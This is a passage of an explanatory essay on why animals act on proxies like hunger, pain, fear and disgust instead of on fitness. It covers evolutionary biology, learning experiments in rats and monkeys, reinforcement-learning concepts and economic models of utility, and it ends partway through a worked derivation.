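# Proxies for survival: why animals act on pain, hunger and fear rather than on fitness, and how artificial agents can be built the same way

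## What is the difference between aiming at fitness and acting on a proxy?

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when animals that carry it leave more descendants than animals that lack it. Over many generations, this has produced animals that mostly do what helps them survive and breed, although as far as anyone can tell, they don't know why they do it. They eat because they are hungry and pull back because something hurts. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to describe this behavior, and people who build artificial agents face the same problem when they decide what a machine should pursue from one moment to the next.

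A blackbird pulls worms out of a lawn on a cold morning because it is hungry. Its energy stores have run down since it last ate at dusk, and eating worms makes the hunger go away. That explains well enough what moves the bird. Blackbirds get hungry today because ancestors that looked for food when their stores ran low left more young than those that sat still. Leaving young explains why hunger evolved but not what moves the bird now, since a blackbird that could never breed would get just as hungry.

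Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a type of organism, to later generations. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as the average number of offspring that animals of a given design produce, rather than the number one animal happens to have. If a hawk kills a well-made blackbird before its first spring, that bird leaves no offspring, but the fitness of its design barely changes. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, explain that a design can also spread by leading an animal to help its kin breed, because kin are more likely than strangers to carry the same design. Biologists call this wider quantity inclusive fitness. Survival adds to fitness only when it helps an animal or its kin to breed. Pacific salmon breed once and die, and a blackbird that lived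 for fifteen years without breeding or helping its kin would have contributed nothing.

A proxy is something an agent can sense and act on immediately, such as sweetness, warmth or pain, and that has usually been correlated with fitness. A motive is an internal state that makes an agent seek or avoid something, though other motives can outweigh it. Hunger, for example, is a motive, and the taste of a worm is one of the proxies that guide it.

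Freshwater plankton respond to light as a proxy for something else that varies with it and benefits them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's argument about why they rise and sink over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought they benefited from a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement keeps them away from predators.

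The idea is older than modern genetics. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer claimed in his *Principles of Psychology* that pains go with actions that harm an organism and pleasures with actions that benefit it. He reasoned that creatures which enjoyed what injured them would have died out. The core of his claim has lasted, though it holds only on average, and a biologist now would write of descendants where Spencer wrote of the maintenance of life.

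### Two kinds of cause

The two accounts of the blackbird illustrate a distinction that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made standard. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers that he considered equally legitimate. One was that the warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter, and another was that it had inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right stimuli from its surroundings. In an interview filmed by Web of Stories, Mayr said such stimuli might be a drop in temperature or a change in day length.

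Proximate causes are the immediate ones, such as the bird's physiology and the shortening day. Ultimate causes are evolutionary, mainly natural selection. Mayr held that they are answers to different questions and so cannot compete. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a reassessment published fifty years later, most biologists still accept this view, though the distinction has also had bad effects and bears on several current disputes.

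For any behaviour, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked separately what causes it now, how it develops in the individual, what it does for the animal and how it evolved. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, recounts that Tinbergen's 1951 book described instinct as a built-in motivational system that works like a hydraulic device. Critics objected that this account assumed innateness and had no believable physiology behind it, and Tinbergen largely conceded. An animal can have motives without a hydraulic mechanism, because a motive need only be a state that pushes behaviour one way and can be outweighed by another state.

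### Four designs for a feeding animal

We can know that selection favoured feeding without knowing what mechanism makes an animal feed. At least four designs could produce this behaviour, and they differ in how much they can adjust.

The most rigid way to act on a proxy is by reflex, a fixed response to a stimulus made without weighing alternatives. A blackbird nestling a few days old gapes when something jolts the nest, whether it is a parent with food or a human finger.

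A built-in motive allows more flexible behavior than a reflex. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives a deliberately crude example: eat when blood sugar falls below some threshold, provided that finding and handling the food does not take too much effort. Because of this condition, an animal with the same low blood sugar will eat on one occasion and stay put on another, depending on how much effort eating would take.

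An animal can also inherit a motive and learn what satisfies it. In another example from Tooby and Cosmides, rats will eat an unfamiliar food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it elsewhere on that rat's body. Rats inherit hunger and a way of finding out what counts as food, but they learn the particular foods. Mayr similarly distinguished birds that inherit the ability to recognize their companions from birds that inherit only a way of learning to do so. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of a sparrow or a warbler, but once independent it seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose follows the first moving object it can and takes that object for its parent.

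The last design would contain an explicit representation of fitness and use it to choose actions. A blackbird built this way would estimate how many descendants each possible action would lead to, then take the action with the highest estimate. An empty stomach would be one more input to the estimate and would not need to feel unpleasant.

Simple mechanisms can produce behavior that looks clever, so it is easy to credit an animal with the wrong design. Okasha cites the hunting spider *Portia*, which picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. The spider makes long detours around obstacles, loses sight of its prey on the way and seems to scan the ground before setting out, but experiments found no planning.

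Experimenters can sometimes tell the designs apart. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used rats that had learned to press a lever for food. If an experimenter then conditions a rat, away from the lever, to dislike the food, a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops must have been pressing with the outcome in view. Dickinson adds a stricter condition, that the animal also be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward, and argues that rats meet both. Okasha finds the stricter condition too demanding as a test of whether an animal acts from anything like beliefs and desires. Even if Dickinson is right about the rats, the goal they represent is food, and this does not show that they represent fitness. Treating evidence of the first as evidence of the second causes a good deal of confusion in this literature.

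### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into the number it learns to increase. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation.

Suppose that the blackbird's reward function pays 1 for each worm it swallows and 0 for everything else. A visit to the lawn has usually brought three worms and a visit to the foot of the hedge one, so the bird's value for the lawn is 3 and for the hedge 1. The fence post from which it can fly to either is also worth 3, so long as the bird goes on to choose the lawn, although it has never eaten a worm on a fence post. Then the ground dries out and the lawn yields nothing. Say that after each visit the bird corrects its estimate by half the error:

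new value = old value + ½ × (worms found − old value)

The bird's estimate of the lawn's value falls from 3 to 1.5 after one barren visit and to 0.75 after the next. That is below its estimate for the hedge, so the bird changes its route. Its reward function stays the same throughout, with a worm still giving a reward of 1.

In the design that combines a built-in motive with learning, inheritance supplies something like the reward function and experience fills in something like the value function. The match is only approximate, because a worm should be more rewarding to a hungry bird than to a full one, so a realistic reward function would have to depend on the state of the bird's body. But the two terms separate what the bird is after from what it has learned about getting it. A fitness-based reward function, by contrast, rewards only the outcome by which the agent is finally judged. A blackbird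 would never get a reward for a worm, only for descendants, and that reward would come long after the bird had foraged, with very little to connect the two.

A fitness-based reward also differs from the explicit representation of fitness in the last of the four designs. An agent could learn from rewards for producing descendants without having any concept of a descendant, just as the blackbird above learns from eating worms without understanding nutrition.

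### Executing adaptations or maximising fitness

Tooby and Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, wrote in an often-quoted sentence that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem for the animal's ancestors. Selection built the mechanism over many generations, but it can't adjust what an individual animal does at a given moment. That behaviour is produced by the mechanism responding to the animal's current surroundings.

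Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with a woman, Susan, salting her eggs. Someone who sees people as maximising fitness would ask how adding salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms, if any, make humans like salt, and how those mechanisms fitted the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, when most of human evolution took place. They accept that some human mechanisms are goal-directed, but the goals are things like staying warm or protecting an infant rather than fitness.

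Symons reached the same position by criticising a research method. Many researchers in the 1980s measured whether people who behaved in a certain way had more children, and if they did, treated this as a Darwinian explanation of the behaviour. Symons replied that an adaptation can fail this test. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the mammals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest young, because they were the sickest to begin with. A trait can also be an adaptation without being useful now. Symons says this is true of the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it currently benefits anyone.

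Much of behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction, describes organisms as if they aimed at fitness. Okasha collects several examples. One textbook author calls reproduction the primary goal of any organism. Stuart West and Andy Gardner describe inclusive fitness as the objective of an organism's social behaviour, and Grafen describes an organism's traits as an instrument it uses to try to maximise a quantity.

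These modellers' results include the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It concerns an animal that feeds in patches and slowly empties each one. To take in as much food as possible over time, the animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there drops to the average for the environment. A blackbird that can average four berries a minute across the neighbourhood, including flying time, should leave a bush when its rate there falls to four. Tooby and Cosmides themselves accept that foraging animals approximately do this. The blackbird might get close without working out the theorem, by following a rule such as leaving after a certain number of seconds without a berry. The theorem gives biologists a reason to look for such a rule and to ask how a bird could gauge the average.

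Read this way, "as if" is a claim about what selection has favoured, which is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides' thesis. They accept that talk of maximising can be useful for building models as long as nobody takes it literally, and Okasha defends the practice on the same terms. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that their goal is to have the queen's offspring reared instead. "Goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour. The bee itself has no such desire and is responding to its hormones.

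Okasha also thinks the idiom conveys that an organism's traits mostly serve one end, which a list of functions would miss. There are exceptions. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which benefits the fluke. A biologist who treated that ant as maximising its own fitness would misunderstand its behaviour. So the "as if" claim can be false, and its truth depends on whether the animal's traits serve the same end, not on what the animal represents.

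The conflict starts when someone expects the animal to keep maximising fitness in any circumstances. It could do this reliably only if something inside it worked out what fitness required in each new case, so saying that it acts "as if" it maximises fitness becomes a claim about what the animal represents. Some researchers made this claim. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, wrote in 1987 that human beings can read their social environment, determine with reasonable certainty which strategy will maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it.

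Tooby and Cosmides object that no all-purpose maximiser of fitness could exist. Any decision rule relies on cues, and a cue helps only where it is correlated with some outcome. Across all possible environments, any cue could go with any outcome, so a rule meant to work in all of them could not use any cue and would have to choose at random. This argument is sound, but it rules out only a maximiser that works in every possible environment, which hardly anyone would defend. It does not rule out a creature that represents fitness and estimates it tolerably well in the range of environments its species actually meets. Tooby and Cosmides also wrote in 1992 that a goal like maximising one's fitness is "probably impossible to instantiate" in any computational system. That looks too strong, because a person who has read some biology can adopt the goal of having as many descendants as possible and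 pursue it, well or badly.

Tooby and Cosmides have a better reply on human planning. Richard Alexander and Paul Turke had proposed that humans are close to being general maximisers of fitness because consciousness lets them imagine the results of their actions beforehand. Tooby and Cosmides agree that people plan and that planning is an adaptation. But a planner needs goals and a way to recognise that it has reached them, and fitness lies too far in the future for anyone to observe when they act. Natural selection therefore had to give the planner nearer goals that had correlated with fitness in the past. For example, people who sweeten their coffee with saccharin successfully plan for the taste of sugar but get none of the food value that the taste used to indicate.

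## Why is it hard to learn what a moment's behaviour does for survival?

An animal that learned without nearer goals such as food and warmth would have to try various actions, notice which ones turned out well for its survival and its young, and do more of those. This would require solving what reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later result.

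Credit assignment is easy for a burn. When a child touches a hot stove, the hand that touched it hurts within a second, and the child has done almost nothing else in that time that could have caused the pain. The effect is large and the child survives to remember it, so one trial is usually enough to learn from.

A blackbird can't easily learn from its own experience that feeding on an open lawn is more dangerous than feeding under a hedge, where cats have more trouble catching it. A cat may not strike until the bird's thousandth morning on the lawn. If the bird also sang from a roof, chased a rival and drank at a pond that day, any of these could have drawn the cat's attention. Nearly every visit to the lawn ends safely, so a single visit has only a tiny effect on the bird's chance of survival. And a bird can't learn from an attack that kills it, so every living blackbird has experienced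 only visits that it survived.

A bird can learn from a near miss with a cat, but only because the cat's rush frightens it, and fear is already one of the motives that learning directly from survival was supposed to replace. A bird can learn even less from how many descendants it leaves. The young from this spring's nest will not breed until next year at the earliest, and the bird that chose the nest site may be dead by the time it has grandchildren.

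### How many trials it would take

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements of real blackbirds. Suppose that feeding under the hedge carries a 1% risk of death each year and feeding on the lawn a 2% risk. An observer tries to tell the two apart by counting deaths. She accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The usual approximation for the number of animal-years she needs under each behaviour is

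n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% level and for 80% power. She would expect about 23 deaths under the hedge and 46 on the lawn.

A blackbird that fed on the lawn for fifteen years would provide 15 of those animal-years. If nothing else killed it, it would have a 74% chance of surviving all fifteen years, compared with 86% if it fed under the hedge.

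An animal could use a less strict rule than a statistician would, choosing whichever behaviour has had fewer deaths so far and picking at random if they are tied. Even with 100 animal-years under each behaviour, far more than any blackbird lives, this rule would pick the lawn nearly three times in ten.

A lineage has the trials that an individual lacks. Ten thousand blackbirds, half of them feeding in each place, provide 5,000 animal-years of each behaviour every year, and selection works without anything counting the deaths. If the preference for hedges is heritable and both types breed equally well, the ratio of hedge-feeders to lawn-feeders grows by about 1% a year. Chance aside, hedge-feeders would go from one bird in a hundred to half the population in roughly 450 years.

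Economists have made the same argument about offspring. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an individual could not judge its choices by the young they produce because it has too few. An inherited liking for certain foods in effect lets an animal draw on the experience of many ancestors instead of only its own.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B produces one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. An individual that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three. Trying each option twice only reduces this to about 26%, and uses up four breeding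 attempts. An individual born with a preference for A averages 5/3 offspring from its choice. One that tries each option once before committing averages 14/9, about 7% fewer, even without counting any offspring lost during the trials.

### What rats can learn about late results

In *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement*, Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths (1992) tested whether hungry rats would learn to press a lever for food that arrived after a fixed delay. Control rats received food on the same schedule whatever they did. Rats learned to press with delays of up to 32 seconds, but at 64 seconds they pressed no more than the controls.

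In a final study, some rats spent time in the chamber with the lever removed before each session, and these rats did learn with a 64-second delay. They had probably learned that simply being in the chamber brought no food, which left the lever as a more likely cause. If so, the earlier failure at 64 seconds was partly a failure to rule out other causes, and not only a result of forgetting. Delay also slowed learning without preventing it in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, where rats told a working lever from a dummy one at all three delays tested.

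Rats need special preparation to learn that pressing a lever brings food a minute later, so they would struggle to learn how foraging in autumn affects the litter they have the next spring. In one famous case, though, rats do connect events that are hours apart.

The psychologist John Garcia came across learned taste aversion while studying the effects of low doses of radiation. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that the doses seemed to do very little except make rats drink less, and only in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles rather than glass. Garcia suspected that the taste of the water was responsible. When he flavoured it with saccharin, irradiated rats largely stopped drinking it.

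In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats a spout that delivered saccharin-flavoured water and set off a light and a noise whenever the rat licked it. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and shocked the feet of others. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Neither tastes being easier to notice nor illness being a stronger punishment than shock can explain this reversal, because either would have led both groups to avoid the same cue more.

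The experiment is standard in textbooks, but it had no control groups. Critics pointed out that illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if it had learned no association. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but are short-lived. So they gave every conditioned rat both treatments on separate days, only one of which followed the cue, and waited several days before testing. Rats almost completely refused to drink when a light had preceded shock or a taste had preceded illness. They had learned nothing measurable from the single trial when a light had preceded illness or a taste had preceded shock.

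Adult rats might have learned this bias from a lifetime of meals, so Domjan and his colleagues tested one-day-old pups. They replaced the light with a cardboard floor because the pups' eyes were still closed. The pups connected taste with illness and texture with shock, but not the other way round. This is good evidence that the bias is largely inherited, although most of the well-controlled work comes from Domjan's laboratory, and he estimates that there are fewer than a dozen studies of the effect.

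An inherited bias of this kind makes credit assignment much easier. A rat that falls ill has walked, groomed, fought and slept over the previous six hours, but if it can link illness only to tastes, nearly all of that is ruled out as a cause. Previous experience rules out more candidates. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium thirty minutes later. Mice that had never tasted the drink before avoided it from then on, while those that had drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water.

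Narrowing the candidates isn't enough, because the day-old pups already had the bias but failed to learn if the illness began thirty minutes after the taste. The brain also has to keep some record of the taste until the illness begins. Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, and found that 34% of them responded to the new flavour. Almost all of these became less active when the mouse stopped drinking. When the researchers later triggered the illness signal, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, and those that the signal activated most strongly responded more strongly to the flavour on a later day. In a 2026 preprint, *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues present evidence that the chemical messenger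 acetylcholine helps the brain link the flavour to the later illness. In reinforcement learning, an eligibility trace is a fading record of recent events that lets a later result change what the agent learned from them.

So some animals solve a hard case of credit assignment, but with a mechanism suited to one kind of problem. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours outside taste aversion. Even there, the rat learns from nausea, which is itself a proxy, so it would not learn to avoid a slow poison that shortened its life by a month without making it feel ill.

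### Learning from someone else's fear

No animal should have to learn about snakes by trial. Earlier experiments had shown that laboratory-raised monkeys with no initial fear of snakes quickly become afraid of them after watching a wild-reared monkey react to one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether such monkeys would learn to fear anything they saw another monkey fear.

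To find out, Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys that were terrified of a live snake and a large toy one. They then edited the tapes so that the same behaviour appeared to be a response to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or silk flowers to get a treat. Monkeys that had seen the snake tapes hesitated far longer than before and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Those that had seen the flower tapes reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

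Cook and Mineka tested another 20 monkeys with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time every monkey saw films of both objects, one shown with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm monkey. Monkeys that had seen fear of the crocodile became afraid of it, but those that had seen fear of the rabbit became afraid of neither object, so watching a frightened monkey had not simply made them nervous of reptiles. In a related experiment, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as well as snakes, so the flowers were not just hard to learn about.

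The laboratory monkeys had never encountered any of these things, so an inherited bias is the most likely explanation. Cook and Mineka are cautious about why it would have evolved, because they had little direct evidence that snakes preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, and even less that crocodiles did. The fear of crocodiles may be a fear of snakes that spreads to similar shapes.

The University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) reported an experiment on how evolution shapes learning, in which Aimee Dunlap and her colleague Stephens kept populations of fruit flies and controlled how reliably colour or odour signalled a bad outcome. Over 40 generations, some populations evolved to learn better about odour than colour, and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted. The flies still had to learn which particular odour to avoid.

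### Disgust before germs

Humans face a credit-assignment problem about as bad as the blackbird's when they try to learn what infected them. Symptoms appear days after the contact that caused them, and by then the person has touched hundreds of things and met dozens of people. The germ is invisible, and most contacts do no harm. Few physicians believed that germs caused disease until the late nineteenth century, yet people had always avoided excrement, rotting meat and open sores.

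They did so because these things disgusted them. *Disgust and Contamination*, a comparison of Ghana and the United States, cites an earlier study by Curtis and colleagues in which people from around the world found pictures that suggested contamination more disgusting than similar pictures that did not. Some triggers, such as faeces, seem to be universal, while others, such as eating insects, depend on where a person grew up. Disgust too therefore combines an inherited motive with learning what to be disgusted by.

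Whether disgust prevents infection is harder to establish. Cepon-Robins, Blackwell and colleagues (2021), in *Pathogen disgust sensitivity protects against infection in a high pathogen environment*, studied the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The sample was 75 people aged 5 to 59 in 28 households, according to the University of Oregon's *UO researchers show how disgust evolved as an emotion*. People who were more easily disgusted had fewer signs of infection in their blood and stools. The Seattle Times (2021) reports that disgust was weaker in communities that lived more by hunting and small-scale farming, where people can't avoid much of what would disgust someone living in a town.

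The Shuar study found a correlation in a small sample, and *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* reports no such link in its title. The link is plausible, and the Shuar study measured infection directly, but with one positive and one negative finding, the size of any benefit is quite uncertain. It is much clearer that people avoided sources of infection without knowing they were doing so.

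### Could a clever animal reason its way to fitness?

Causal reasoning is an alternative to trial and error. A blackbird that understood cats could infer that lawns are dangerous from the facts that cats kill birds, that cats hide near lawns, and that it can't watch for cats with its beak in the turf. This is a fair objection to everything above about sample sizes, because one piece of causal knowledge can guide many choices, so a creature that has it needs far fewer trials.

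But reasoning can only combine estimates that the bird already has. To choose between lawn and hedge by their effect on fitness, the bird would need to know how likely a cat is in each place at this hour and how many worms it would find there. It would also need to know how much one more worm improves its chance of surviving the night, how its condition in March affects the number of eggs it lays in April, and how many of the young from those eggs will breed. Most of these quantities are as small and slow to appear as the 1% difference in the illustration.

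Predicting the consequences of each action would also take a lot of computation. If the bird can choose among five actions each minute, there are 5⁶⁰, or about 10⁴², possible sequences in an hour. This overstates the difficulty, since a sensible planner would group similar sequences together. Even so, it would have to stop looking ahead at some point, and a blackbird's fitness is settled years after any point it could reach. Robson compares the situation to chess. Deep Blue could examine every continuation for only a few moves, and then had to score the resulting position by the pieces left and their placement. The scores stood in for the chance of winning, and a programmer could estimate them from many complete games. Hunger and fear serve the same purpose in an animal, with the lives of its ancestors corresponding to the complete games.

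Humans can learn what helps them survive more easily than blackbirds can, because they can talk. Someone killed by a mushroom can't use the lesson, but people who hear about the death can, even if they were born after it. Talking also lets people pool their experience. If half of a village of 100 people did one thing and half did another, they would accumulate the 2,300 person-years needed for each in 46 years. However, someone would have to keep count, and the two halves would have to be alike in other respects. Hardly anyone arranged for either before modern science.

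In 1854 the London physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in households supplied by two different water companies. No single household could have learned from its own experience which supply was more dangerous. Covid-19 also called for knowledge pooled from many people. Aaron Blackwell, one of the researchers in the Shuar study, told The Seattle Times that disgust protects poorly against such a disease, partly because there is nothing to see and avoid. People had to find out from tests and case counts that someone who looked well could infect them.

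Science can thus give people a fair estimate of what some of their actions do for their survival, which no other animal has, but it doesn't change their feelings nearly as easily. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, argue that the brain's system for learning fear responds automatically to ancient threats and is hard to influence by thinking. A person can know that a snake is rubber and still flinch, or know that a clean-looking hand may carry a virus and feel no disgust at shaking it. Economists have built models to examine whether a creature that knew the consequences of its actions would still do better with proxies.

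## Would a rational creature still need proxies?

In economics, a utility function assigns higher numbers to the things an agent prefers, and it can either describe the agent's choices or produce them. In his 2001 survey, Robson calls an individual rational to the extent that it maximises its utility using all the information it has. A rational creature could therefore want anything. It could want worms for their own sake, or want only descendants and eat worms because they help it have them. The second creature seems like it should leave more descendants, and three economic models examine whether it would.

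Economists in this field often write as if Nature were a designer who picks a utility function for each creature. This is shorthand for natural selection acting on heritable utility functions.

### Gambles that no ancestor met

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual that repeatedly chooses between gambles whose odds it doesn't know, which is called a bandit problem. Selection can't have given the individual the right answer, because its ancestors never met these gambles. It can still find the better one if it has a utility function that scores each outcome and a simple rule for using the scores. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, describes Robson's rule for two gambles, which requires no beliefs about probabilities. The individual tries the gambles in turn and keeps a running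 total of the difference in utility. Once the total passes a set threshold, it sticks with whichever gamble is ahead.

Suppose two unfamiliar shrubs appear near a blackbird's nest. One yields two berries on every visit, and the other yields either none or five with equal chances, an average of 2.5. But a bird gains less from each further berry as it fills up, so say that two berries add 0.02 to its expected number of offspring and five add only 0.03. Then the first shrub is worth 0.02 a visit and the second only 0.015. A bird whose utility counted berries would tend to settle on the second shrub, so it would do better with a utility that followed the berries' contribution to offspring, which would tend to lead it to the first. Robson shows that any rule that does best whatever the gambles are must lead to the same choices as maximising that contribution.

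The bird gets its reward when it eats the berries, so it can learn which shrub is better without waiting to have offspring. But the bird also starts out knowing nothing. It is harder to see why a creature would need to like berries if it already understood what eating them led to.

### What full understanding would change

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything besides successful descendants. The creature in their model makes a single choice. It can take an option, such as eating, or leave it, and either way it has some chance of success, which stands for surviving long enough to reproduce. It gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure and an extra amount y from the act of eating. If p′ is its estimate of the chance of success after eating, and q′ its estimate after going without, it eats when

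y + p′ > q′

A creature with y = 0 eats only because it thinks eating will help it reproduce, while one with a positive y also eats because it likes food.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value of y, the creature's liking for food, makes it indifferent between eating and going without when the two are equally good on average. If the creature's estimates are correct, this value is zero, and any liking for food would only make it eat when it shouldn't. So a creature that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants.

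One of their examples shows what ignorance changes. The chance of success after eating varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one occasion to the next, and the creature always perceives it exactly. The chance after going without is always 1/3, but the creature doesn't know this and in effect guesses a number between 0 and 1 at random. The best liking for food is then y = 1/3. Working the example through for both kinds of creature gives these chances of success:

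| | No liking for food (y = 0) | Liking for food (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that going without gives 1/3 | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Guesses at random | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The liking harms the creature that knows and helps the one that guesses, although it recovers less than half of what the guessing cost.

Samuelson and Swinkels think that selection can produce a taste for a food far more easily than inborn knowledge of nutrition, even though the knowledge would be better to have. Some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and those whose liking serves them best leave more young, however long the chain of causes from carrots to offspring. To produce a brain that knows about vitamin A and what it does for the body, selection would have to get vastly more details right by trial and error. People seem to be born with some basic knowledge of grammar, which would fill a couple of dozen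 pages, but even today's rather rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

Because the liking makes up for a mistake, its strength need not match the value of the thing liked. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however much courtship matters to its fitness. Urges should be very strong where an individual's judgement is a poor guide. A person can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels remark that people are unlikely to have reliable information that waiting longer is a good idea.

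Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept this account but reject a conclusion they think the economists draw from it, that what creatures enjoy is unrelated to what is good for their fitness. They are right that this doesn't follow, because if creatures tend to underrate the most beneficial actions, correcting the error will make those actions enjoyable. But Samuelson and Swinkels also expect choices with a large average benefit to carry a large utility, so the objection hardly applies to them.

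Korb and Brumley also argue that feelings probably evolved before prediction, so early animals had only likes and dislikes to act on, and these had to correlate with fitness. In their simulation, creatures on a grid began by underrating one action. When liking and prediction evolved together from the start, the average liking for that action reached 0.63. When prediction started to evolve 150 steps later, it reached 0.84. In other runs, liking correlated positively with fitness when the creatures underrated the action, negatively when they overrated it, and not at all when they judged it correctly. The correlations were only about 0.01 in size, so these runs show the direction of the effect but give little reason to think it is large.

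Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. For example, each crossing of a swamp might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and be otherwise uneventful, while a mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and make the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly per encounter, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will almost certainly fall ill and stop eating it, so the total risk stays at 0.2%. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe learns nothing from an uneventful crossing, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A fear that doesn't depend on the person's own beliefs is therefore much more useful against the snake.

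An individual's judgement can also be better in some situations than in others. A hunter may know a lot about this season's game but very little about whether famine will follow years of plenty. His view that a hunt is too dangerous therefore deserves more weight than his view that he can do without the steak in front of him. A liking for steak strong enough to overrule the second view would also push him into hunts he rightly thinks are too dangerous. A moderate liking can suit both decisions if leaving a visible steak uneaten also feels bad. In one numerical example, where success is again worth 1, the best design adds 1/8 for taking the option and subtracts 1/4 for passing it up when it is in plain sight. On this account, temptation was useful to people's ancestors and is not just a result of modern abundance.

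### How a desire can carry inherited information

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, draft) separates two kinds of information. One kind, s, has stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The other kind, t, is local, such as where the food is today, and an individual can only get it by looking around. The individual knows t but has no belief about s, though selection can build s into what the individual wants.

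Their simplest case can be worked out in full. Suppose that a blackbird has to settle how much fat to put on before winter. Call the amount it chooses x, and call the amount that would turn out best the state. Too much is as bad as too little, and fitness is

y = −(x − state)²

so the best possible score is 0 and anything else is a loss. Both s and t are estimates of the state, right on average but with independent, normally distributed errors. The variance of the error is v_s for the inherited estimate and v_t for the bird's own. There is no other information about the state.

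First, take any chooser whose information gives the state a mean of m and a variance of v. Its expected fitness from choosing x is

E[y] = −(x − m)² − v

Nothing it does can change v, so its best choice is x = m.

Someone who had both estimates would average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. Precision here means 1 divided by the variance. The mean would be

m = Ls + (1 − L)t, where L = (1/v_s) ÷ (1/v_s + 1/v_t)

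L is the relative precision of the inherited information, and this m is the best possible choice. But the bird has only t. If it wants only fitness, it will choose x = t, which makes no use of the inherited information.

Now give the bird a dislike of straying from s, with strength k, so that its utility is U = y − k(x − s)². Judging by t alone, it expects a utility of

E[U] = −(x − t)² − v_t − k(x − s)²

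This is highest where its slope is zero:

−2(x − t) − 2k(x − s) = 0, which gives x = (t + ks) ÷ (1 + k)

The bird's choice is now an average of t and s, in which s has a weight of k/(1 + k). For the best choice that weight has to equal L, so k must be L/(1 − L). The utility function that leads the bird to the best choice is therefore

U = y − [L/(1 − L)](x − s)²

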